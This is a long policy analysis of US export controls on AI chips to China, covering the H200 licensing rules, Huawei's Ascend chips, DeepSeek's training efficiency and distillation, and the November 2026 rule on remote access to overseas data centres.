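Nvidia (2025) recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. That summer, during trade talks with China, the administration changed its mind. In August it agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese regulators then banned imports of the chip.

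President Trump refused to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its newest generation of chips, but on 8 December he announced that it could sell the H200. The H200 dates from 2024 and has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. The government had imposed a licence requirement on the H20, rated at 2,368, eight months earlier, and was now offering to license a chip rated almost seven times higher.

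### The rule of 15 January 2026

The January rule put the H200 decision into the regulations. It provides case-by-case review for chips below its limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure includes the chip's memory both inside and outside the package, so a designer cannot stay under the limit by moving some of it outside.

The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The text of the Bureau of Industry and Security rule sets these further conditions:

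- The exports must not delay any American customer's order. Making the chips must not use factory capacity that would otherwise produce equal or better chips for American users.
- The total TPP shipped to China and Macau must not exceed half of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from the product's launch.
- The chips must not go to military, intelligence or weapons users. The buyer has to screen its own customers, describe its physical security and list certain foreign customers who will use the chips remotely.
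- A laboratory with its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale has to test a sample from each shipment there and confirm the chip's specifications.

An exporter that cannot certify all this still faces a presumption of denial. So does anyone shipping the chips to China from a third country, or selling them to a Chinese company's operations abroad.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States for testing before it can export them. They are then subject to a 25 per cent import tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government chose to collect its share through an import tariff.

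### Where the limits fall

These speeds already count each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so TPP is speed times bit length.

| | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,600 | 2,600 × 8 = 20,800 | 6,000 |
| Limit for case-by-case review | | 21,000 | 6,500 |
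| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | 8,000 |

The MI325X is AMD's closest equivalent to the H200. It reaches 99 per cent of the TPP limit and 92 per cent of the memory limit, while Nvidia's next generation is well above both. BIS names the H200 and the MI325X as examples and, as with the A100 in 2022, appears to have chosen the products first and then drawn the line just above them. The rule does not link either limit to a task that a Chinese buyer could perform only with chips above it.

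The memory limit addresses the weakness that the H20 exposed, since a chip with little processing power and extremely fast memory would now fail the test. But the new limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second is more than four times the one TrendForce reported for the 2025 letters.

The cap depends on American sales. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, which would allow about 1 million for China. As 3DTested's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* observes, the cap effectively rules out chips designed only for China, because they would have no American sales and therefore a quota of zero. That includes any designed to fit just under the limits.

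The supply condition may be harder to meet. The Institute for Progress argues that new H200s would compete with other American AI chips for at least one scarce input, such as memory or advanced packaging. If so, an exporter could honestly certify sales from existing stock but not from new production.

### Licences and deliveries in 2026

By May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more companies were getting licenses but deliveries were still negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the United States allowed each company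 up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

The Chinese government was now the main obstacle. In July officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese chips for inference. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

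On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Even at the H20's price of about $12,000, that would pay for only 200,000 chips, which cannot account for the whole stockpile in Hong Kong. Nvidia may have recorded the other sales in different quarters, or the sources may have overstated the number of chips in the stockpile.

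Chinese companies also kept buying American products that needed no special permission under the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of more than $35 billion.

### Huawei's chips and foreign availability

To meet the legal test for foreign availability, a country must be able to get enough comparable items to make the control ineffective. China's main alternative to American AI chips is Huawei's Ascend series. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the specifications of the Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip at the end of 2025. The last row applies the earlier calculation for a model with 70 billion weights and one user.

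| | Ascend 910C | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 12,032 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 3,200 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Tokens per second | 46 | 57 | 69 |

The 910C's TPP is five times the H20's and not far below the H200's, but it would generate text more slowly than either chip. It also performs worse in practice than its specifications suggest. The Council on Foreign Relations cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performed 60 per cent as well as an H100, although its TPP is 76 per cent as high.

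The gap in quantity is much wider. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from 200,000 to 400,000 chips, while Nvidia expected to make 4 to 5 million, most of them far more powerful. The council calculates that even if Huawei had made 800,000, their combined computing power would have been about 5 per cent of the total for Nvidia's chips. Some of Huawei's chips used nearly 3 million processor dies that TSMC had illicitly made for it in Taiwan.

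The council had expected Huawei to release nothing better than the H200 until the Ascend 960 in the last quarter of 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought the training version forward by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. Memory is one bottleneck. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei ships its own high-bandwidth memory without naming the source, but that in November no Chinese manufacturer was yet making it in volume.

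Chinese suppliers can dominate their domestic market and still leave buyers short of chips, because both governments have largely closed that market to Nvidia. Huawei's Eric Xu said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90 per cent of the domestic market, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But at the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that if they could get enough comparable Chinese chips, so the legal test for foreign availability was probably not met in 2026.

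### Whether sales slow Chinese substitution

Supporters of sales argue that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers customers they could not win in open competition. ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours the sales, writes in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that the American ban "had been achieving exactly what China wanted". It adds that the H200 is a good chip but no longer America's best. Developers who have to use Huawei's chips also help to fix its unreliable software, which strengthens the argument for sales. The Chinese government had already pushed DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei chips, and the attempt failed.

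Opponents answer that China cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so each imported chip adds to its computing power instead of replacing a Chinese chip. The Institute for Progress expected the Chinese government to protect Huawei's sales through purchasing rules whatever the United States did. The institute estimated that without American exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026, and that unlimited H200 sales would reduce this to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

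The January cap reduces the likely effect of H200 sales but still leaves it substantial. The council's middle estimate is that Huawei will make 1 million chips in 2026, each with a TPP of no more than 12,032, for a combined TPP of at most about 12 billion. One million H200s would add 15.8 billion, more than doubling that supply. The 200,000 or fewer that Chinese officials were reportedly willing to let in would add at most about 3.2 billion.

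The events of 2026 support the opponents on one point, since the offer of H200s did not persuade the Chinese government to give up on domestic chips. But they also misjudged that government. The institute expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in large numbers, and the council thought the earlier refusal of H20s was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. When better chips became available, Chinese officials restricted those too, which fits ITIF's view that they wanted a protected market. Large sales might still have weakened Huawei by taking its customers, but China never let in enough H200s to test this.

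## DeepSeek and software efficiency: more capability from permitted chips

Nvidia's H20 had fast memory that made it more useful but did not count towards its rating. Better software can also make a chip more useful without changing its rating, by reducing the number of operations a task takes. The best-documented case is V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024.

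### What DeepSeek spent on V3

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chips with slower links that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek measured the training in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
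| Training to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Final training on instructions and reasoning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The cluster would need about 57 days for this. The $5.6 million is the estimated cost of renting the chips for one successful run. DeepSeek states that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. The last stage looks especially cheap because V3 learned to reason partly from the output of another DeepSeek model in the R1 series, whose own training is not included in the total.

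DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It is the same size as DeepSeek's V3, but its developers relied more on reinforcement learning. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, rates R1's reasoning as equal to that of OpenAI's o1, at a much lower training cost.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, estimates that training V3 took about 250 billion operations per token. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that is 3.7 trillion trillion operations, an average of about 386 trillion per second for each chip. The H800's peak is 989 trillion per second at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. V3's training used both, so the chips averaged between 20 and 39 per cent of their peak, much like NCAR's Cray X-MP, which averaged about a quarter. V3 was cheap to train mainly because it needed few operations, and its chips did not run unusually close to their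 peak.

### How V3 saved computing

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Most of the network is divided into small blocks called experts, a design known as a mixture of experts. For each token, the model uses eight experts selected from 256, plus one that handles every token. Zhao and colleagues compare V3's 250 billion operations per token with 2,448 billion for Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama model, which uses all its weights for every token. The design reduces the arithmetic required but not the memory. At 8 bits each, V3's weights fill 671 gigabytes, more than eight H800s can hold.

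DeepSeek also did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers, where developers had usually used 16-bit numbers. This can double a chip's speed, but an 8-bit format covers a narrow range of values. If a group of numbers contains one very large value, scaling the group to fit that range can round the small values to zero. DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups, some of only 128, so that a large value affected only its own group.

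Another difficulty was that the H800 kept running totals to only about 14 bits, which produced errors of nearly 2 per cent in one test. DeepSeek's programmers fixed this by moving each subtotal, after every 128 steps, to circuits that add in 32 bits. When they trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, the models' error with 8-bit arithmetic stayed within 0.25 per cent of their error with 16-bit arithmetic.

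The H800 has the same TPP at 8 bits as at 16, so the rating doesn't reflect the gain when a developer learns to do the same work with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

The slow links were harder to work around. V3's experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to move between chips, which would otherwise have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek's programmers divided the work so that the chips exchange data for one batch while calculating on another. If calculation and exchange each take 50 milliseconds, a step takes 50 milliseconds instead of 100.

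They also limited each token to experts in at most four servers. A token first crosses the slower network between servers, then reaches its experts over the faster links inside each server. Managing this traffic occupied 20 of the 132 processing cores on each chip, or about 15 per cent.

### Tencent's model and "Whack-a-Chip"

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) used a similar case in *Whack-a-Chip* to argue that export controls on hardware are futile. In November 2024 the Chinese company Tencent released the weights and training code for Hunyuan-Large, another mixture-of-experts model. Tencent states in the code's README file that it trained the model on H20s.

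Gupta and colleagues examined Tencent's code for signs of which hardware it used, but did not train a model themselves. The code uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia first supported in the A100's generation, and a method of transferring data directly between chips that Nvidia restricts to its data-centre products. These clues narrow the hardware to a few recent data-centre chips, but nothing in the code distinguishes an H20 from an A100 or an H100, so the evidence for the H20 is Tencent's own statement.

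If the statement is true, a company could train a strong model on chips below the threshold. But *Whack-a-Chip* compares Hunyuan-Large only with other open models, such as Llama 3.1, so it does not show that Tencent had matched the best American models. It also omits the number of chips and the training time. Gupta and colleagues put the H20's performance at three quarters of the H100's, but its processing speed is only about 15 per cent of the H100's, so Tencent may have needed many more chips than their figure implies.

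The paper does not estimate what Tencent could have trained with the same money and unrestricted chips, so it does not show that the controls were futile. Tencent had also used A100s and H100s for other models. It may have bought some of those chips legally before the controls, but its use of them suggests that it did not consider weaker chips equally good.

Gupta and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that software can change a product after its sale. Nvidia's drivers, the programs that operate its cards, block direct data transfers between RTX 4090 gaming cards. In June 2024 a start-up called Tiny Corp published a driver that allowed them.

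One proposal is for the government to choose the harmful uses that worry it most, set benchmarks for them, and train models on restricted hardware to see how well they do. The tests would show the least computing power that an important task requires, which the 1995 Stanford study tried to find for supercomputers. Officials would have to repeat the tests as software improved.

### Measuring software efficiency

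Researchers measure gains in software efficiency by how much less computing is needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a model reaches a certain test score after a trillion trillion operations, and a model from the following year reaches it after a third as many, efficiency has tripled.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites published estimates of software efficiency gains ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. The low end is close to a 2024 estimate of 2.83 times, a rate at which the computing needed for the same capability halves every eight months.

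Part of the reason is that few pairs of models can be compared cleanly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of capability and measures how much capability rises when the training budget stays about the same. The estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. Short intervals between models can badly distort annual rates. If a model needs a fifth of the computing to match one from the previous month, extending that rate to a full year gives a gain of about 244 million times (5^12).

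Researchers also disagree about what drives the gains. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in the main training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computing each took to develop. A developer with no more than eight H100s could have produced half of them. Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow this research dramatically, although the computing needed for innovations that used significant resources doubled every year.

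*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers replaced an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, and learned to balance the size of a model against the amount of training text. Both changes save more computation as the training budget grows. Barnett's finding suggests that a company with few chips can discover better methods, but if this second paper is right, a company with many chips benefits more from them.

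### What a chip at the threshold can do after three years

If the computing needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *k* each year, then after *t* years one chip can do the training work that once took *k* to the power of *t* chips. Suppose training a model takes 10,000 chips rated at exactly 4,800 TPP. This table shows how many of the same chips the job would need later.

| Years later | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 60 |
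|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,333 | 1,000 | 167 |
| 2 | 1,111 | 100 | 3 |
| 3 | 370 | 10 | 1 |

The threefold column matches an example in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), in which a job that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 needs only about 1,000 in 2024. The last column is not a literal estimate, since progress may not continue at that rate and a large model would not fit in one chip's memory.

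To withhold the same capability, BIS would have to keep lowering the threshold. If software efficiency tripled every year, the threshold would have to fall from 4,800 to 1,600 after one year, 533 after two and 178 after three. The hypothetical 64-core server processor without AI circuits has a TPP of 380, so by the third year the rule would cover ordinary processors. BIS has left its main processing threshold unchanged since October 2022. After four years at this rate, one chip just below the threshold could do training work that would have required 81 such chips at the start.

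### Why more chips still help

American companies can use efficient software too, and DeepSeek published its methods. Suppose an American company has 100,000 chips and a Chinese company has 10,000 of the same kind. The American company can train a model as soon as the job needs no more than 100,000 chips, and the Chinese company has to wait until better software brings that down to 10,000. If the two always have equally good software, the delay is:

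Delay in years = log(ratio of chips) ÷ log(*k*)

With ten times as many chips, the American company stays about 25 months ahead if *k* is 3, a year ahead if *k* is 10, and seven months ahead if *k* is 60. Faster software progress shortens the lead from a given hardware advantage but does not eliminate it, because the American company has moved on to a harder model by the time the Chinese company catches up.

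The lead may even grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the computing used for notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. A company that matches that growth and also makes its software 2.83 times as efficient each year increases its effective computing by a factor of 11.6 a year. A company limited to the same chips gains only a factor of 2.83. However, a threshold on the speed of each chip does not stop a buyer from adding more chips that fall below it.

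How much the decay matters depends on the government's goal. If it wants a lead over China, a fixed threshold can keep working, since both sides improve. If it wants to keep a particular capability out of reach, such as a model that helps to design weapons, the threshold only delays access. *The Closing Window* takes this second view and warns that limits on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

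Running a model for many users also takes many chips. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek averages 1,850 tokens per second from each H800 when V3 or R1 is writing answers. At that rate, sending 20 tokens per second to each of a million people takes about 10,800 chips, more than five times as many as the company used to train V3.

Slow connections are a particular handicap here. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a system using the kind of network DeepSeek used could generate at most 67 tokens per second for one user. With the much faster links in Nvidia's GB200 systems, the limit would be about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical, but the engineers who calculated them had already done a lot to work around the slow network.

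DeepSeek was still short of computing power in October 2026, when Shan and Patel (2026) wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that it "cannot buy the compute it needs". The company charges twice as much for its service at busy times, which is consistent with a shortage, although a company with plenty of chips might do the same.

### DeepSeek's 2026 models and their chips

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, according to its release list (DeepSeek, 2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes a Pro model with 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and a Flash model with 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much arithmetic per token as the previous version, V3.2, and a tenth as much memory for its record of the conversation.

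DeepSeek then released V4.1-Flash on 10 September, with 552 billion weights, of which it activates 8 billion for reading and 16 billion for writing (DeepSeek, 2026). DeepSeek reports that it performs better than the larger V4-Pro and serves more users at lower cost, and the company decided to phase out V4-Pro. It released an improved version of V4.1-Flash on 17 October.

It is less clear that these models show what permitted chips can do. The announcement of V4.1-Flash does not name the chips DeepSeek trained it on. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported that the V4 models carry traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Chinese companies from buying.

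A model starts as random numbers, and training adjusts them without erasing every trace of the original values. Unemployment Labs recovered these traces from published weights and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Six models released since April by four Chinese companies matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H800. Unemployment Labs confirmed the match for V4-Flash on actual Blackwell chips. The method identifies the chips that created the initial weights, which Unemployment Labs acknowledges is evidence, but not proof, that the same chips were used for training.

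If DeepSeek did train V4 on Blackwell chips, V4's performance is evidence that the company got around the controls, but it is little evidence of what software can achieve with chips below the threshold. V3 remains better evidence of that.

DeepSeek has also been adapting its software to Huawei's chips. In its tests on Nvidia and Huawei hardware, typical inference work ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast when V4 overlapped calculation with communication. In June, Feng reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (2026) that Chinese chips were succeeding at running models but struggling with training. DeepSeek's next model, V5, may therefore be a harder test, since the company reportedly plans to train it on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to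 train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the plan to a Chinese newspaper that cited industry sources.

### The gap with American models, and distillation

DeepSeek estimated, based largely on public benchmarks, that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. In the company's own tests, V4-Pro scored slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and was further behind Gemini in general knowledge.

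The gap seems to have narrowed later in the year. Franzen (2026), in VentureBeat, reports that V4.1-Flash beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on benchmarks, but that early outside tests suggested better value for money rather than a clear lead in ability. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* found that the October version came closer to frontier models, which implies it still trailed them.

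A lag of three to six months is surprisingly short. If software improves threefold a year and both sides have the same methods, the formula above implies that the American side has only 1.3 to 1.7 times as much computing. If software improves sixtyfold a year, the ratio is still no more than about 8. American companies probably had an advantage larger than 1.3 to 1.7 times, so Chinese developers may have had better software, used banned chips, or used American models to speed up their own work.

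Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers also do this with their own models, as DeepSeek did when it used R1's outputs to train V3. Distilling a competitor's model lets a company benefit from computing that the competitor paid for. Suppose an American company uses 100 units of computing to train a model, and a Chinese company reaches the same scores with 10, partly by training on the American model's outputs. The usual measure would show a tenfold gain in efficiency, although the second model depended on the 100 units used for the first.

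The most specific accusation is against another Chinese company, Moonshot. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, and had switched access methods to avoid detection. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Kratsios also said that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and used others in Thailand. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Unemployment Labs later matched K3's weights to Blackwell chips, which supports the hardware claim, but its method cannot show whether any training text came from Fable.

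The computing needed to train V3 depended on the number of active weights and the amount of text, so distillation could not explain why it was so low. If some of that text came from a stronger model, however, distillation could help explain why V3 performs so well for the computing it used. A performance threshold does not prevent distillation, because the buyer needs only access to the American model, and the American company's own chips produce the answers.

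## The 2025 and 2026 rules on total computing power and remote access

A per-chip threshold does not limit how many chips a buyer can have. The 1.3 million H20s that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered had a combined TPP of about 3.1 billion, about the same as 194,000 H100s, which the same companies could not buy without a licence. A limit on shipments to China also does not affect chips in other countries, which Chinese companies could use over the internet.

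The United States has tried twice to limit total computing power. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped how much most countries could import, but the government never enforced it. A narrower rule of November 2026 requires a licence when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than a set total of computing power.

### Renting chips abroad

A company that rents AI chips sends its programs and data to a distant data centre, which runs them and returns the results. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power this way was not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein.

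Since November 2023 an exporter has needed a licence to sell a controlled chip to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chip was going. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, and when the government stopped enforcing that rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, even for subsidiaries outside China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). An exporter therefore needed a licence to sell 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, but the subsidiary could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without a licence.

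One such supplier is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) appeared five days before President Biden left office. It sorted countries into three groups, much as the 1996 computer rule had sorted them into four.

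| Group | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | No cap on total computing power |
| Most other countries | Brazil, India, Israel, Poland | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 |
| Countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau | China, Iran, Russia | Presumption of denial |

The cap of 790 million TPP was enough for about 49,900 H100s or 14,100 of the newer B300s. Small orders fell under a separate exception and did not count towards the cap. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H100s.

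Large data-centre companies could apply for their own allowances. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two kinds. A company from the United States or certain allied and partner countries could get a single authorisation to build almost anywhere, while other companies could get one for specified locations. BIS explained that purchases under the second kind did not count against the national cap. For example, if a company in India gets a licence for 10,000 H100s, the chips use up 158 million TPP, a fifth of India's allocation. If the company then qualifies for its own allowance, its later purchases no longer count against India's.

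For certain transactions, the rule also required the buyer to promise not to transfer the chips outside the allied group, and Hogan Lovells notes that this covered renting them out remotely. If a shipment exceeded 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the promise before the first chip left.

Caps on chips would achieve less if a foreign company could copy a finished American model, so the rule also controlled model weights. An exporter needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations, about 27 times what DeepSeek's V3 needed. Better software would have weakened this threshold too. If efficiency triples every year, a developer can match a 10^26 model two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and the new model's weights fall outside the control.

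The Trump administration announced in May 2025, when exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule, that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster reports protests from industry and American partners and allies. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed most of it, including the control on model weights.

By then the government had found another way to restrict models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. The directive applied to one company's products and did not require exporters to calculate how much computing a model had taken to train.

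### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply AI chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' TPP ratings. BIS reviews applications case by case.

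The rule attaches the licence requirement to the chips and makes it depend on who will use them. Some summaries, such as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), say that it treats remote access as an export, which is not strictly correct. The requirement continues after delivery, so if a data centre that already has its chips starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if somebody else imported the chips.

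The rule adds together the computing power of data centres that are "linked", which Morrison Foerster explain as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents 500 H200s to Chinese customers at each of two sites. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the operator needs a licence.

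Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Chips already in transit when the rule took effect can still be delivered if they arrive by 21 December.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users. It considers these systems a smaller threat to national security.

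A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this part if suppliers meet the reporting requirements. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports. The separate requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies still applies to exempt companies.

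The official announcement, BIS (2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The rule came a week after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. That affair probably explains the rule's timing better than its content. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had earlier reported that the administration might show industry a cut-down replacement for the Diffusion Rule as soon as September.

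### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The number of chips that takes a data centre over the threshold is 12 million divided by the TPP of one chip, rounded up. For the H200, 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758, so it takes 758 chips.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips that exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 56,000 | 215 |

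Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72 chips as the GB300 NVL72. At 56,000 TPP per chip, a rack comes to about 4.03 million TPP. A data centre can therefore provide two racks to Chinese companies without a licence, but a third would bring the total to 12.1 million and require one.

The B300 gets its high rating from 4-bit arithmetic, which some programs cannot use. Three racks of B300s perform about 972 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, while 758 H200s perform about 1,500 quadrillion. A customer who trains with 8-bit numbers gets about a third less computing from B300s for the same aggregate TPP.

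DeepSeek's V3 is a rough guide to what a Chinese developer could do below the threshold. DeepSeek trained it with 2.79 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H200s for this training. With 757 H200s, the most a data centre could provide without a licence, the same run would take about 153 days, compared with DeepSeek's 57. If software has since tripled in efficiency each year, training an equally capable model would now take about 17 days.

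Training a model at the Diffusion Rule's weights threshold of 10^26 operations would take the same 757 chips about 14 years if they averaged 30 per cent of their 16-bit peak. The threshold on total computing power is therefore low enough to prevent the largest training runs at a single rented site, but it allows models of the kind that made DeepSeek famous.

The threshold of 12 million TPP will also cover smaller installations as hardware improves. At the growth rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit speed, one rack of 72 chips would exceed it within two and a half years of the B300's release, and sooner if 4-bit speed grows faster. Any data centre renting one such rack to a Chinese company would then need a licence.

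### Split sites and hidden customers

A developer could get round the rule by renting from several places. With 700 H200s at each of ten unlinked data centres, it would have 7,000 chips and about 111 million TPP, nine times the threshold, without exceeding the threshold at any one site. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese companies from the rest. It lists the threshold and the method of adding sites together as key subjects for public comment.

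The definition of linked sites addresses part of this objection. An operator that connected its sites to train one large model would probably have to count them together. Running a finished model is easier to divide among unlinked sites, because one user's question does not depend on another's. At the speed DeepSeek reports for V3 and R1, 757 H800s could generate answers for about 70,000 people at once, and ten unlinked sites of that size could serve ten times as many.

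Verifying customers may be harder, because suppliers and data centres have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns them, and a Chinese developer could rent through a company registered elsewhere. Under the recommender exemption, how the chips are used also matters, since chips used to recommend videos can also train a language model. An operator would need to see its customer's programs, or at least detailed records, to notice a change in use.

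The BIS licence for the five countries partly addresses this problem, because it applies before the chips arrive and does not depend on what the supplier knows about the data centre's customers. The government can also impose import restrictions or further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, and can put foreign companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods.

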